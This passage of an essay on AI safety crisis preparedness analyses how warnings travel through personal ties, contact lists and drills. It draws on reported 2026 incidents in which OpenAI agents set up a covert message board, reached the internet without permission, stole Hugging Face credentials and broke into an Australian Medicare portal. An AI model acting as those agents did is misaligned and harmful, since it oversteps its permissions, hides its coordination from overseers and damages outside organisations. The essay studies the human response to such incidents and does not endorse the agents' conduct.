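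Some OpenAI employees had seen warning signs weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to similar activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken over the server hosting the message board. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realize that the board existed or that the messages between agents were significant. The news had failed to reach the right people even though they worked at the same company and presumably had each other's contact details.

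On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, there was a new alert about agents on OpenAI's systems, but the responders saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. When the two companies compared their findings, they realised they were probably investigating the same incident, which OpenAI announced on 21 July.

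The companies had therefore been in touch for three days before they understood what had happened. As in the ELICIT game, each held part of the answer, but neither knew which part the other needed. OpenAI doesn't say whether Hugging Face had already found the server name on 17 July. If it had, one frank conversation that day might have been enough for them to work out what had happened.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, counts the ten days from the start of the intrusion. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on the day it found the evidence, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone had made the connection. No record shows whether anyone used a friendship or an old working relationship to speed things up.

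### From OpenAI to the Australian government

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered the break-in only when it reviewed its models' earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent had seen some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

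Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, at 2.42am eastern Australian time, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. The email described a vulnerability in the portal and offered a briefing.

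The agency's security team found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox on a Friday afternoon. The team began validating the report on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the agency informed the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, the same day. The minister learned of the incident that week, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email.

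| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's part | 21 July | 24 September |

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI noted the incident, at least 29 more before it sent the email, and another nine inside the Australian government. If someone at OpenAI had known a person at the AI Safety Institute, a phone call on 10 September could have saved most of the nine days. The contact could have saved the 29 days only if that employee had been free to call in August. Whether anyone at OpenAI had such a contact is undocumented. The most senior conversation came last, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's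 chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long".

OpenAI could act quickly when it had a routine to follow. On 6 July, one day after responders discovered the takeover, it told JFrog about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited in JFrog's server software. Security teams regularly report flaws to software suppliers, but they have much less practice telling a foreign government that an AI agent has broken into one of its websites. That may be why OpenAI reported the break-in as it would any other flaw, by writing to a public inbox.

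Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said the company would now notify those affected immediately, and had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Immediate notification would shorten the wait, but early reports contain more mistakes, so recipients need a way to ask questions and get corrections.

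### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

A week after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, employees of competing AI companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it was published (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day, and the blogger Simon Willison later reported 1,324.

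About 86% of the later total had signed by the end of the first day. This suggests that the organisers gathered many of the names privately beforehand, although hundreds of people could also have signed within hours of seeing the letter online. If the organisers did gather names privately, nobody had to go first in public, which would have helped people who were unwilling to sign before others did.

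akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the first day's list. It has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, who add to the total but can't reassure anyone who is waiting for people she knows to sign. Anthropic accounts for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62, which together make 98% of the total. The remaining signatories came from smaller companies, such as Thinking Machines, so the letter was broad mainly in the sense that it joined four large competitors.

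In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes an estimate of how many employees at each lab had signed the letter when the estimate was made. It put the share at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind, using staff numbers from LinkedIn. Perhaps Anthropic's staff know one another better, or more of them already agreed with the letter's request. It may also have mattered that their chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders signed.

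The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names two nonprofits that helped organise the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. It is undocumented how they recruited signatories and what part friends and former colleagues played. The final list doesn't show whether the letter spread through close friends, acquaintances or a company-wide message. Knowing when each person signed and who had asked them would help.

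In February, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their companies to jointly refuse certain military uses of AI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the organisers said they belonged to no AI company or political group, verified the signatures and let people remain anonymous. The signatories accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies, and wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Chwe modelled this problem. An outside organiser with a verified list can act as a broker between employees who have never met, and show how many are willing to act without exposing any of them.

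The July letter was also easy to sign because its signatories asked for the tools to slow down without asking anyone to slow down yet. They also avoided saying how bad the worst outcome might be. thezvi admired this as a good compromise between how much a letter says and how many important people will sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, thought the letter played down the danger. The signatories also disagreed with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow down, while a colleague who signed said he was not in favour of stopping.

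OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees probably had little to fear from signing once the endorsements were public. The letter is good evidence that over a thousand people at competing companies can publicly agree on a mild request, but weak evidence that they would walk out together or pass on a warning their employer wanted to keep quiet.

### What AI companies tell one another

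Companies can also warn one another through formal channels. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, lists information-sharing among its initiatives, alongside work on security and on biological and cyber risks. But the list doesn't show who at each company receives a warning, how quickly they receive it, or which incidents the companies have agreed to report. It is also unclear whether OpenAI used the Forum to warn its competitors in July.

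Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that AI executives publicly pressed OpenAI to explain the Hugging Face attack. They may have asked in public because private questions hadn't worked, or because they thought everyone should hear the answer. OpenAI replied that it would publish a report "for everyone" once its review was complete.

OpenAI presented some findings on 5 August at Black Hat, the conference where Kaminsky had explained the DNS flaw in 2008, and published the full report on 26 August, five weeks after its first announcement. A public report reaches companies that belong to no forum and have no friends at OpenAI. But five weeks is a long wait for a competitor that may be running similar tests, unless OpenAI had briefed it privately.

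OpenAI gave some outside safety researchers closer access. It asked METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, to analyse the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited their analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. The alerts that staff had misjudged in May, June and early July fell outside that period, so the analysis gives outsiders no independent account of why staff misjudged them.

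Competition law may be another obstacle. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, expects antitrust issues if companies coordinate a slowdown. Warning a competitor about a dangerous behaviour is a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down, but a cautious employee might still want a lawyer to approve the message first. On a Friday night, that could delay the warning for the whole weekend.

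Companies may have to report to governments before they have to tell one another anything. On 10 November, the Australian government released 18 recommendations after investigating the Medicare incident. One would make it mandatory to report dangerous AI behaviour, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). Kwon had already told the Sydney hearing that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of breaches. A legal deadline could have shortened the 29 days before OpenAI's email, though the government would also need a contact address that is monitored at night. OpenAI is drawing up rules on which behaviours its staff must escalate and who decides whether to notify outsiders.

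## Which ties should an AI safety community build before a crisis?

OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal waited almost 36 hours in a public inbox. A call to someone the sender knew at the right agency would have been quicker, but so would a call to an emergency number that somebody answers at night. People who want the AI safety community to prepare for a crisis disagree about which kind of remedy deserves most of the effort. Some would deepen trust among the people likely to do the most important work. Others would look for contacts outside the community, or write procedures that strangers can follow.

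### Trust first

Some AI safety researchers expect most of the work that matters to happen in the last months or years before transformative AI. If they are right, the main job now is to prepare the people who will be working then. Those people should already have learned the relevant subjects, know how much rest they need, and be used to one another. Groups of two to four people might get far more done than they do today if they trusted one another, all knew they wanted the same thing, and had learned how the others talk. This is a hunch, but knowing how a colleague talks would help when, for example, Ada calls something "a bit worrying" on a Friday night. Ben, unlike Finn, knows her well enough to tell whether she means he should cancel his weekend.

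Friendships may also be an efficient source of acquaintances. If Eva becomes close to Finn, she will probably meet Gita, Hugo, Iris and Jon at his birthday party, so one strong tie also gets her four weak ones. This works only if the friend belongs to another circle. If Eva spends the same time getting closer to Ada, whose friends she already knows, she meets nobody new.

A close group can also put newcomers off. In one American city, a newcomer to the local effective altruism group found the members friendly but tiring to be with, because they were already good friends and he had missed much of their history. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money, and it supplied many of AI safety's early staff and donors.) He talked to people online instead, so in a crisis the group would have one fewer tie to wherever he works.

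### Breadth first

People who want more outside contacts say that the community has talked to itself for too long. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes years of discussion behind closed doors among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, one of the most common complaints about the community was that it is "too insular". Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with other groups of voters. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, wants to recruit "regular people" to talk about the danger in their own communities, a role that Gould and Fernandez call the gatekeeper.

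The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He thinks a popular movement would end up campaigning about data centres and child safety instead of the risk of human extinction. He also fears that a badly run one would damage the community's two main assets, its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. This is a serious objection to a mass movement, but a weaker one to crisis contacts, because a trade union official can help on a Friday night without sharing Eva's priorities, as long as the official knows who Eva is and takes her call.

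The policy institute Chatham House recommends a narrower range of ties, between technical experts and governments. In its account of the WannaCry cyberattack, experts could talk to one another without the constraints of national politics and ordinary diplomacy. It also recommends private back-channels between decision-makers, like the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Large international meetings are too slow for an emergency, but they give people a shared vocabulary to use later in a private call. Chatham House would also include energy, mining and telecommunications companies in the emergency channels. These companies are exposed to the same shocks, and few AI safety researchers are likely to know anyone who works at them.

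Those who put trust first can reply that a contact in a ministry is of little use if he doesn't believe what he hears. The Red Dawn emails reached 25 federal officials and probably changed little. So a wide network helps only where a contact has already had a chance to judge the caller, perhaps on a less important matter.

### Procedures first

Critics within effective altruism think the movement depends too much on who knows whom. Funders, employers and the people they support are often friends or housemates. This makes criticism awkward, shuts out capable people who lack connections, and makes it easier for someone dishonest to exploit the trust. Relying on personal ties also gets harder as a movement grows, because a smaller share of members know the leaders or anyone who can vouch for them. The critics admit that other professions have the same problem and that they have no good way to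 compare effective altruism with those professions.

Introductions don't always fix this. A student organiser who regularly introduced her members to outsiders had the impression that about half the time this only made her more central, because the members had one conversation, didn't follow up, and came back to her for another contact.

A procedure can work between people who have never met. After the inadequate international response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, humanitarian agencies divided their work into sectors such as shelter, health and telecommunications, each with a lead agency. An aid worker who needs tents can find out whom to call without having a friend there. Another reason to start with procedures, according to Chatham House, is that crises tend to activate existing arrangements instead of producing new ones. For example, governments had a full draft of an amendment to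 phase down certain refrigerant gases years before they were willing to agree to it, so they could act relatively quickly when they were ready in 2016.

OpenAI was following a procedure when it wrote to the public inbox in Australia, but the procedure wasn't designed for the situation, and nobody who knew the agency was there to say so. People are more likely to use a procedure if they have tried it out with the people at the other end, and trying it out together is already a kind of tie.

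The objections to personal connections are strongest where a circle hands out money, jobs or membership. They apply less to a phone call between friends, because Ada takes nothing from anyone else by ringing her friend Ben first. So it would make sense to use open procedures for admitting members and taking reports of problems from outsiders, and to rely on personal trust for checking and vouching.

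### Matching ties to tasks

Much of the disagreement goes away once the task is clear, because the people arguing often have different tasks in mind.

| Task | Ties that suit it | What to agree beforehand | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing on a warning | Acquaintances in many organisations, at least two in each | To phone at once instead of waiting for the next chat | Simulations based on phone records |
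| Checking a secret claim | A few trusted people with different sources | Who may see the evidence, and that they judge it separately first | The murder mystery experiment; the naming flaw |
| Acting jointly across companies | Overlapping ties between the same companies, or an outside organiser whom employees trust | How many must agree before any names become public | Models; Centola's health forum; the two open letters |
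| Reaching a government | An official who knows the caller, and a duty officer who answers at night | What counts as an emergency and who receives the report | Conficker; the Medicare portal |

Checking a secret claim is the hardest of these to prepare for. Ada's closest friends are the easiest people to ask, but they are the most likely to have heard the news from her or from the same source. She needs at least one person who works somewhere else and whom she would trust with the document, and few people have many friends like that.

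A contact's place in the organisation probably matters more than their rank when trying to reach a government. An official who can phone the minister's adviser at two in the morning may be more useful than a minister Eva has met once. This is an inference, since the cases in which a warning stalled don't show which contact would have got it through.

### A budget of 100 hours a year

Suppose Eva can spend 100 hours a year on people outside her circle. If a close friendship takes 30 hours a year and an acquaintance takes four, she can keep up two close friends and ten acquaintances (2 × 30 + 10 × 4 = 100), or 25 acquaintances and no close friends. These hours are guesses and will vary widely between people.

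Under stress, Eva might have a 50% chance of calling each close friend and a 5% chance of calling each acquaintance. If the chances are independent, she calls at least one person 85% of the time with two close friends and 10 acquaintances (1 − 0.5² × 0.95¹⁰), and 72% of the time with 25 acquaintances (1 − 0.95²⁵). The two friends are more useful than the 15 extra acquaintances if she only needs to get word out of her circle.

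She may instead need someone in a particular organisation. If it could be any of 50 organisations and each of her contacts is in a different one, the mixed set has a 24% chance of including someone from the right one, and the 25 acquaintances have a 50% chance.

A written contact list also changes the comparison. If going through a list raises the chance that she calls each acquaintance from 5% to 20%, she calls three people on average with the mixed set and reaches at least one 97% of the time. With the acquaintances, she calls five on average and reaches at least one over 99% of the time. Writing the list is probably the best use of an hour in the budget. But the list won't make an acquaintance willing to look at a leaked document or risk his job, so if nobody in Eva's circle has a close friend outside it, she should still choose the two friends. If Dan already has such friends, the circle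 may gain more from her 25 acquaintances. The five of them should tell each other whom they know before they start, so that they don't all spend their hours on the same people.

Joint action needs several ties to the same circle. With a threshold of two, meaning that people join only after two of their contacts have, the smallest bridge between two circles has three ties. Counting both people's time, these take 24 hours a year if acquaintances are enough and 180 if the ties have to be close friendships. With a threshold of four, the bridge needs ten ties, which take 80 or 600 hours. Acquaintances may be enough for an easy step, as in Centola's forum, but a walkout might need friendships. Two circles of five people, with 1,000 hours between them, would spend most of that time on a single ten-tie bridge of close friendships.

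Ties take less effort to build when people form them through work they would do anyway. Under pressure, InfoCo's managers turned to colleagues they knew from earlier project teams. A funder who wants ties between a company and a government institute may therefore do better to pay for a joint project lasting several months than for a reception. Speed networking seems especially doubtful, because many people who meet this way probably never follow up.

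### Lapsed ties and how to revive them

Eva budgeted on the assumption that every tie needs upkeep. Coleman thought relationships die out if people don't maintain them. Burt, who studied business ties between investment bankers over four years, wrote that relationships will "die of natural causes unless an effort is made". If half of Eva's bridges lapsed every year, only one in eight would be left after three years. But Burt later qualified his view, writing that when two friends move to different cities, their friendship lies inactive until there is an occasion to revive it.

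*Dormant Ties* (Levin, Walter and Murnighan, 2011) tested how much is left of such relationships. The researchers asked 224 executives on part-time business courses in the United States and Canada to contact two people they had not communicated with for at least three years, one they had once been close to and one they had known only slightly. The executives asked both for advice on an important work project. They then rated both, along with two people they had already consulted about the project, whom the researchers picked at random. The 129 executives who completed both surveys gave the following average ratings. The times are typical totals, converted from the paper's logarithms assuming base 10.

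| Contact | Useful knowledge | New insights | Trust | Time spent consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, close | 5.63 | 5.07 | 5.86 | About 180 minutes |
| Current, distant | 5.20 | 4.94 | 4.17 | About 110 minutes |
| Dormant, once close | 5.70 | 5.72 | 5.47 | About 80 minutes |
| Dormant, once distant | 5.59 | 5.93 | 4.50 | About 60 minutes |

Former close contacts had kept most of their trust, and both kinds of dormant contact offered more new insights than current ones, having since worked elsewhere and learned different things. Levin and colleagues point out that an apparent structural hole between two groups may contain many dormant ties.

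There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. The executives chose which old contacts to approach, so they could avoid anyone unhelpful. A second sample partly answers this worry. In it, other executives ranked ten dormant contacts, then approached their first choice and one of the others at random, and the lower-ranked people were about as useful as the favourites. The difference in time may also be misleading. The projects had typically been running for four months, so the executives had had longer to spend time with their current contacts, and the figures leave out the time it took to find the old ones and catch up on personal news. Finally, advice on a project is a small favour that didn't require anyone to keep a secret or sign anything.

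Rondi, Levin and De Massis (2024), in *The Reconnection Process*, studied how attempts to reconnect go wrong, combining fieldwork in the textile district of northern Italy with an experiment in which American workers read short scenarios. These attempts can fail, sometimes dramatically, when the two people don't refresh the relationship and so don't trust where they stand with each other. They need to remember their shared past, catch up, and see the relationship in the same way. Someone calling about an emergency would be tempted to skip these steps. If Eva hasn't spoken to an old colleague for seven years and opens with a rumour about a dangerous AI system, he may wonder what has happened to her.

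It would be better to call former colleagues before there is any emergency. At the rates in the table, maintaining one acquaintance takes four hours, which is enough time for three or four conversations with former colleagues. According to Levin and Walter (2018), nearly all executives who reconnect with old contacts enjoy it, so people might keep up the habit. Researchers who have moved between universities and AI companies would be good people to start with, since they probably have many old colleagues on the other side. They should also put these colleagues on their crisis lists, since phone records from emergencies suggest that few people would think of an old colleague unprompted.

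### Small circles with several bridges

A community could combine the two kinds of tie in small trusted circles, each joined to a few others by several bridges. The bridges need to overlap if people wait for two examples before they act, and they need to be independent if the circles are to stay in contact when someone is ill or under orders to keep quiet. Three ties can meet both needs. Eva's tie to Finn and Dan's tie to Gita share nobody, so either pair can pass on the news if the other can't. Dan's tie to Finn adds the overlap needed for the open letter. If each of the four people has a 20% chance of being out of reach, the circles lose contact only about 10% of the time, compared with 36% if Eva and Finn are the only link.

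For a larger example, take ten circles of five people in a ring, with three such ties between each pair of neighbouring circles. If each person can spend 100 hours a year on ties, the 50 people have 5,000 hours in total. The 30 ties between circles would take 240 of those hours (about 5%) if they were between acquaintances, or 1,800 (36%) if they were between close friends. Joining every circle to every other would require 135 ties. That would take 1,080 hours with acquaintances, but the 8,100 hours needed for close friendships would exceed the total available.

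With a threshold of two, a letter that everyone in one circle has signed can spread all the way round the ring. If one circle refuses to sign, the letter can still reach the circles beyond it from the other direction, but two circles that refuse could cut off those between them. News would have to cross as many as five bridges, so a few ties between acquaintances on opposite sides of the ring would help it arrive sooner, as long as nobody gave up a tie to a neighbouring circle to make room for them.

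Some evidence supports several parts of this design. Clustered ties spread a behaviour better than scattered ones in Centola's experiment, and friendships across units helped in Krackhardt and Stern's six simulated trials. The case for independent bridges rests only on arithmetic. Nobody appears to have tested the whole combination, even in a simulated AI crisis, so the overall design is an inference.

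The three linked teams did poorly in the murder mystery, which counts against a community of small circles because it could easily get stuck in the same way. To reduce this risk, a few people in different circles could look at the evidence before hearing anyone else's opinion, then send their conclusions to one person to compare. That person would need a deputy, and the job should probably rotate so that nobody becomes a permanent hub.

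Maharaj (2025), in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, also argues for redundancy. Maharaj, who has a background in ecology, would build warning systems and human back-channels at every scale, from a single household or organisation to a country. She almost wants a fragmented ecosystem, because many overlapping arrangements are harder to knock out than one. She also asks whether a safety measure creates new risks. A map of who trusts whom could do this, because it would show an intruder whom to impersonate. Each circle should keep its own part of the map, even if this makes the network harder to plan.

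### Contact lists and triggers

Contact lists go out of date. If each entry has a 20% chance of becoming wrong in a year, almost half will be wrong after three years (1 − 0.8³). The Conficker group didn't discover that some of its contact details for foreign operators were wrong until it needed them. A good list would give a deputy for every name, a second way to reach each person, and someone who can vouch for the caller. Calling everyone on the list twice a year would show which entries still work and keep the ties from lapsing.

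People also have to recognise when to use the list. If they have not agreed beforehand what counts as an emergency and who decides, they could spend much of the available time arguing. AI companies have begun to solve a similar problem with frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to certain measures if its models gain specified dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes one framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Crossing its "yellow line" calls for extra protection and oversight, while crossing its "red line" can stop further development or release.

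A community without any formal power could use two levels as well. Crossing the yellow line might only trigger a group call within 12 hours. Crossing the red line might mean that named people contact a government and everyone else stops speculating in public. The first signs of an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage or security breach, as the early alerts did to OpenAI's own staff. If the yellow line required proof that an AI system was responsible, the call would come too late. The threshold should be low enough that the group sometimes meets over a false alarm, and the call should take little enough effort that nobody minds.

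Some governments have set deadlines for companies to report incidents. According to Zhang and colleagues, a California law requires developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less afraid to report early.

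These rules reduce the need for personal ties in the cases they cover. A friend's call is still useful in the first few hours, or when a company doesn't think an incident qualifies. It is also useful in countries without such rules, as the 29 days before OpenAI's email to Australia suggest.

### Joint exercises

Chatham House recommends scenario exercises so that decision-makers develop "muscle memory". People in the AI safety community have also proposed fire drills. In one, everybody spends a day or a week pretending that an AI company will demonstrate a startling new system in a week, that two journalists want interviews, and that there is an emergency meeting at five o'clock. In another, a team tries to finish its next two months of work in one week. At least one group that discussed such a drill never held it, perhaps because other work always seemed more urgent.

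The case for exercises rests mainly on the judgement of practitioners, and it isn't clear how much better people perform in a real crisis after one. But an exercise also shows what is wrong with a plan, and that benefit needs less proof. Ada could start one with a single call on a Friday evening, and the group could record when each person heard, what the message said by then, and who had a queue of unanswered questions. The record might show, for example, that 12 of 50 people never heard anything.

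Some exercises should end in a false alarm, so that people practise saying they were wrong and standing down. Others should include people from ministries and rival companies. If the same close friends practise together every time, they will get better at talking to one another, which they already find easy. Organisers should also tell outsiders about each exercise in advance, since a convincing message about a fictional emergency could easily reach them.

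### Confidentiality and competition law

A close friend at an AI company may know what has happened and be forbidden to say. If he tells Eva anyway, he risks his job, and she still has only a rumour that she can't use openly. It would be better for companies to decide in advance which kinds of incident their staff may report to which outsiders. Eva could then quote what she hears, and officials could ask the company to confirm it.

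People who don't have such permission can sometimes get others to act without telling them the secret. Vixie got experts onto planes without telling them why, and CERT found the right suppliers with a first survey that didn't mention the flaw. Eva's friend might be free to say "check your systems for this today" even if he can't explain how he knows. Such a request works only if she trusts him a great deal, and each false alarm reduces that trust.

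Competition law is a separate obstacle. It usually targets rivals who agree to limit what they sell or to fix prices, so a joint decision by AI companies to slow down could look suspicious whatever its purpose. Telling a competitor that a model has started to break out of its test environment should be easier to defend, particularly if the message doesn't mention prices, customers or release dates. Lawyers at several companies could approve a standard form for such messages now, so that in a crisis an employee would only have to fill in what happened, when, and what the recipient should check.

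Chatham House suggests anonymous or combined reports where competition discourages companies from sharing details. These could reveal that several companies have the same problem, but recipients can't contact an anonymous sender with questions. In the Hugging Face case, the companies had to talk directly to connect their findings. Chatham House also proposes non-binding protocols that set out each company's role in a crisis. It admits that conditions for this are currently highly unfavourable, and suggests presenting the protocols as apolitical arrangements for gathering evidence and maintaining stability. Employees who already know their counterparts at other companies might find it easier to draft protocols their managers can accept, as long as lawyers take part.

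### Months or years of warning

If the community has several years, it should spend most of its effort on the ties that take longest to form. These include friendships between people at different companies, joint research with government institutes, and careers that take safety researchers into ministries and emergency planning. Many of these ties will lapse before anyone needs them, but the study of dormant ties suggests that much of their value would survive. New people can also join in that time, so open admission and variety among the members matter more.

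If the group has six to twelve months, about the time Cotra thought might separate automated research from uncontrollable superintelligence, it probably can't turn many strangers into close friends. It can still introduce Ada to Gita, arrange a project that puts three or four people from each of two organisations in regular contact, and get lawyers to approve a message form. Old colleagues become more valuable then, because an hour's conversation can restore trust that once took years to build. The group could also hold two or three exercises and fix what goes wrong.

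With only a few days, people have to rely on the ties they already have. They can go through their lists, phone dormant contacts who are likely to remember them well, and put everyone on one call. Those with friends in two circles should introduce them to each other immediately instead of relaying every message themselves. A group that doesn't yet know which official to contact should assign one person to find out right away, because it may take all weekend.

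Nobody knows which of these situations the community is in, so it makes sense to start with steps that are quick and useful in all of them, such as the contact list, the two trigger levels, a first exercise and a few calls to old colleagues. Together these might take each person ten or fifteen hours. The rest of the time budgeted for the year can go to ties that take longer to build, and people who expect a crisis soon should spend more of it reviving old relationships than starting new ones.
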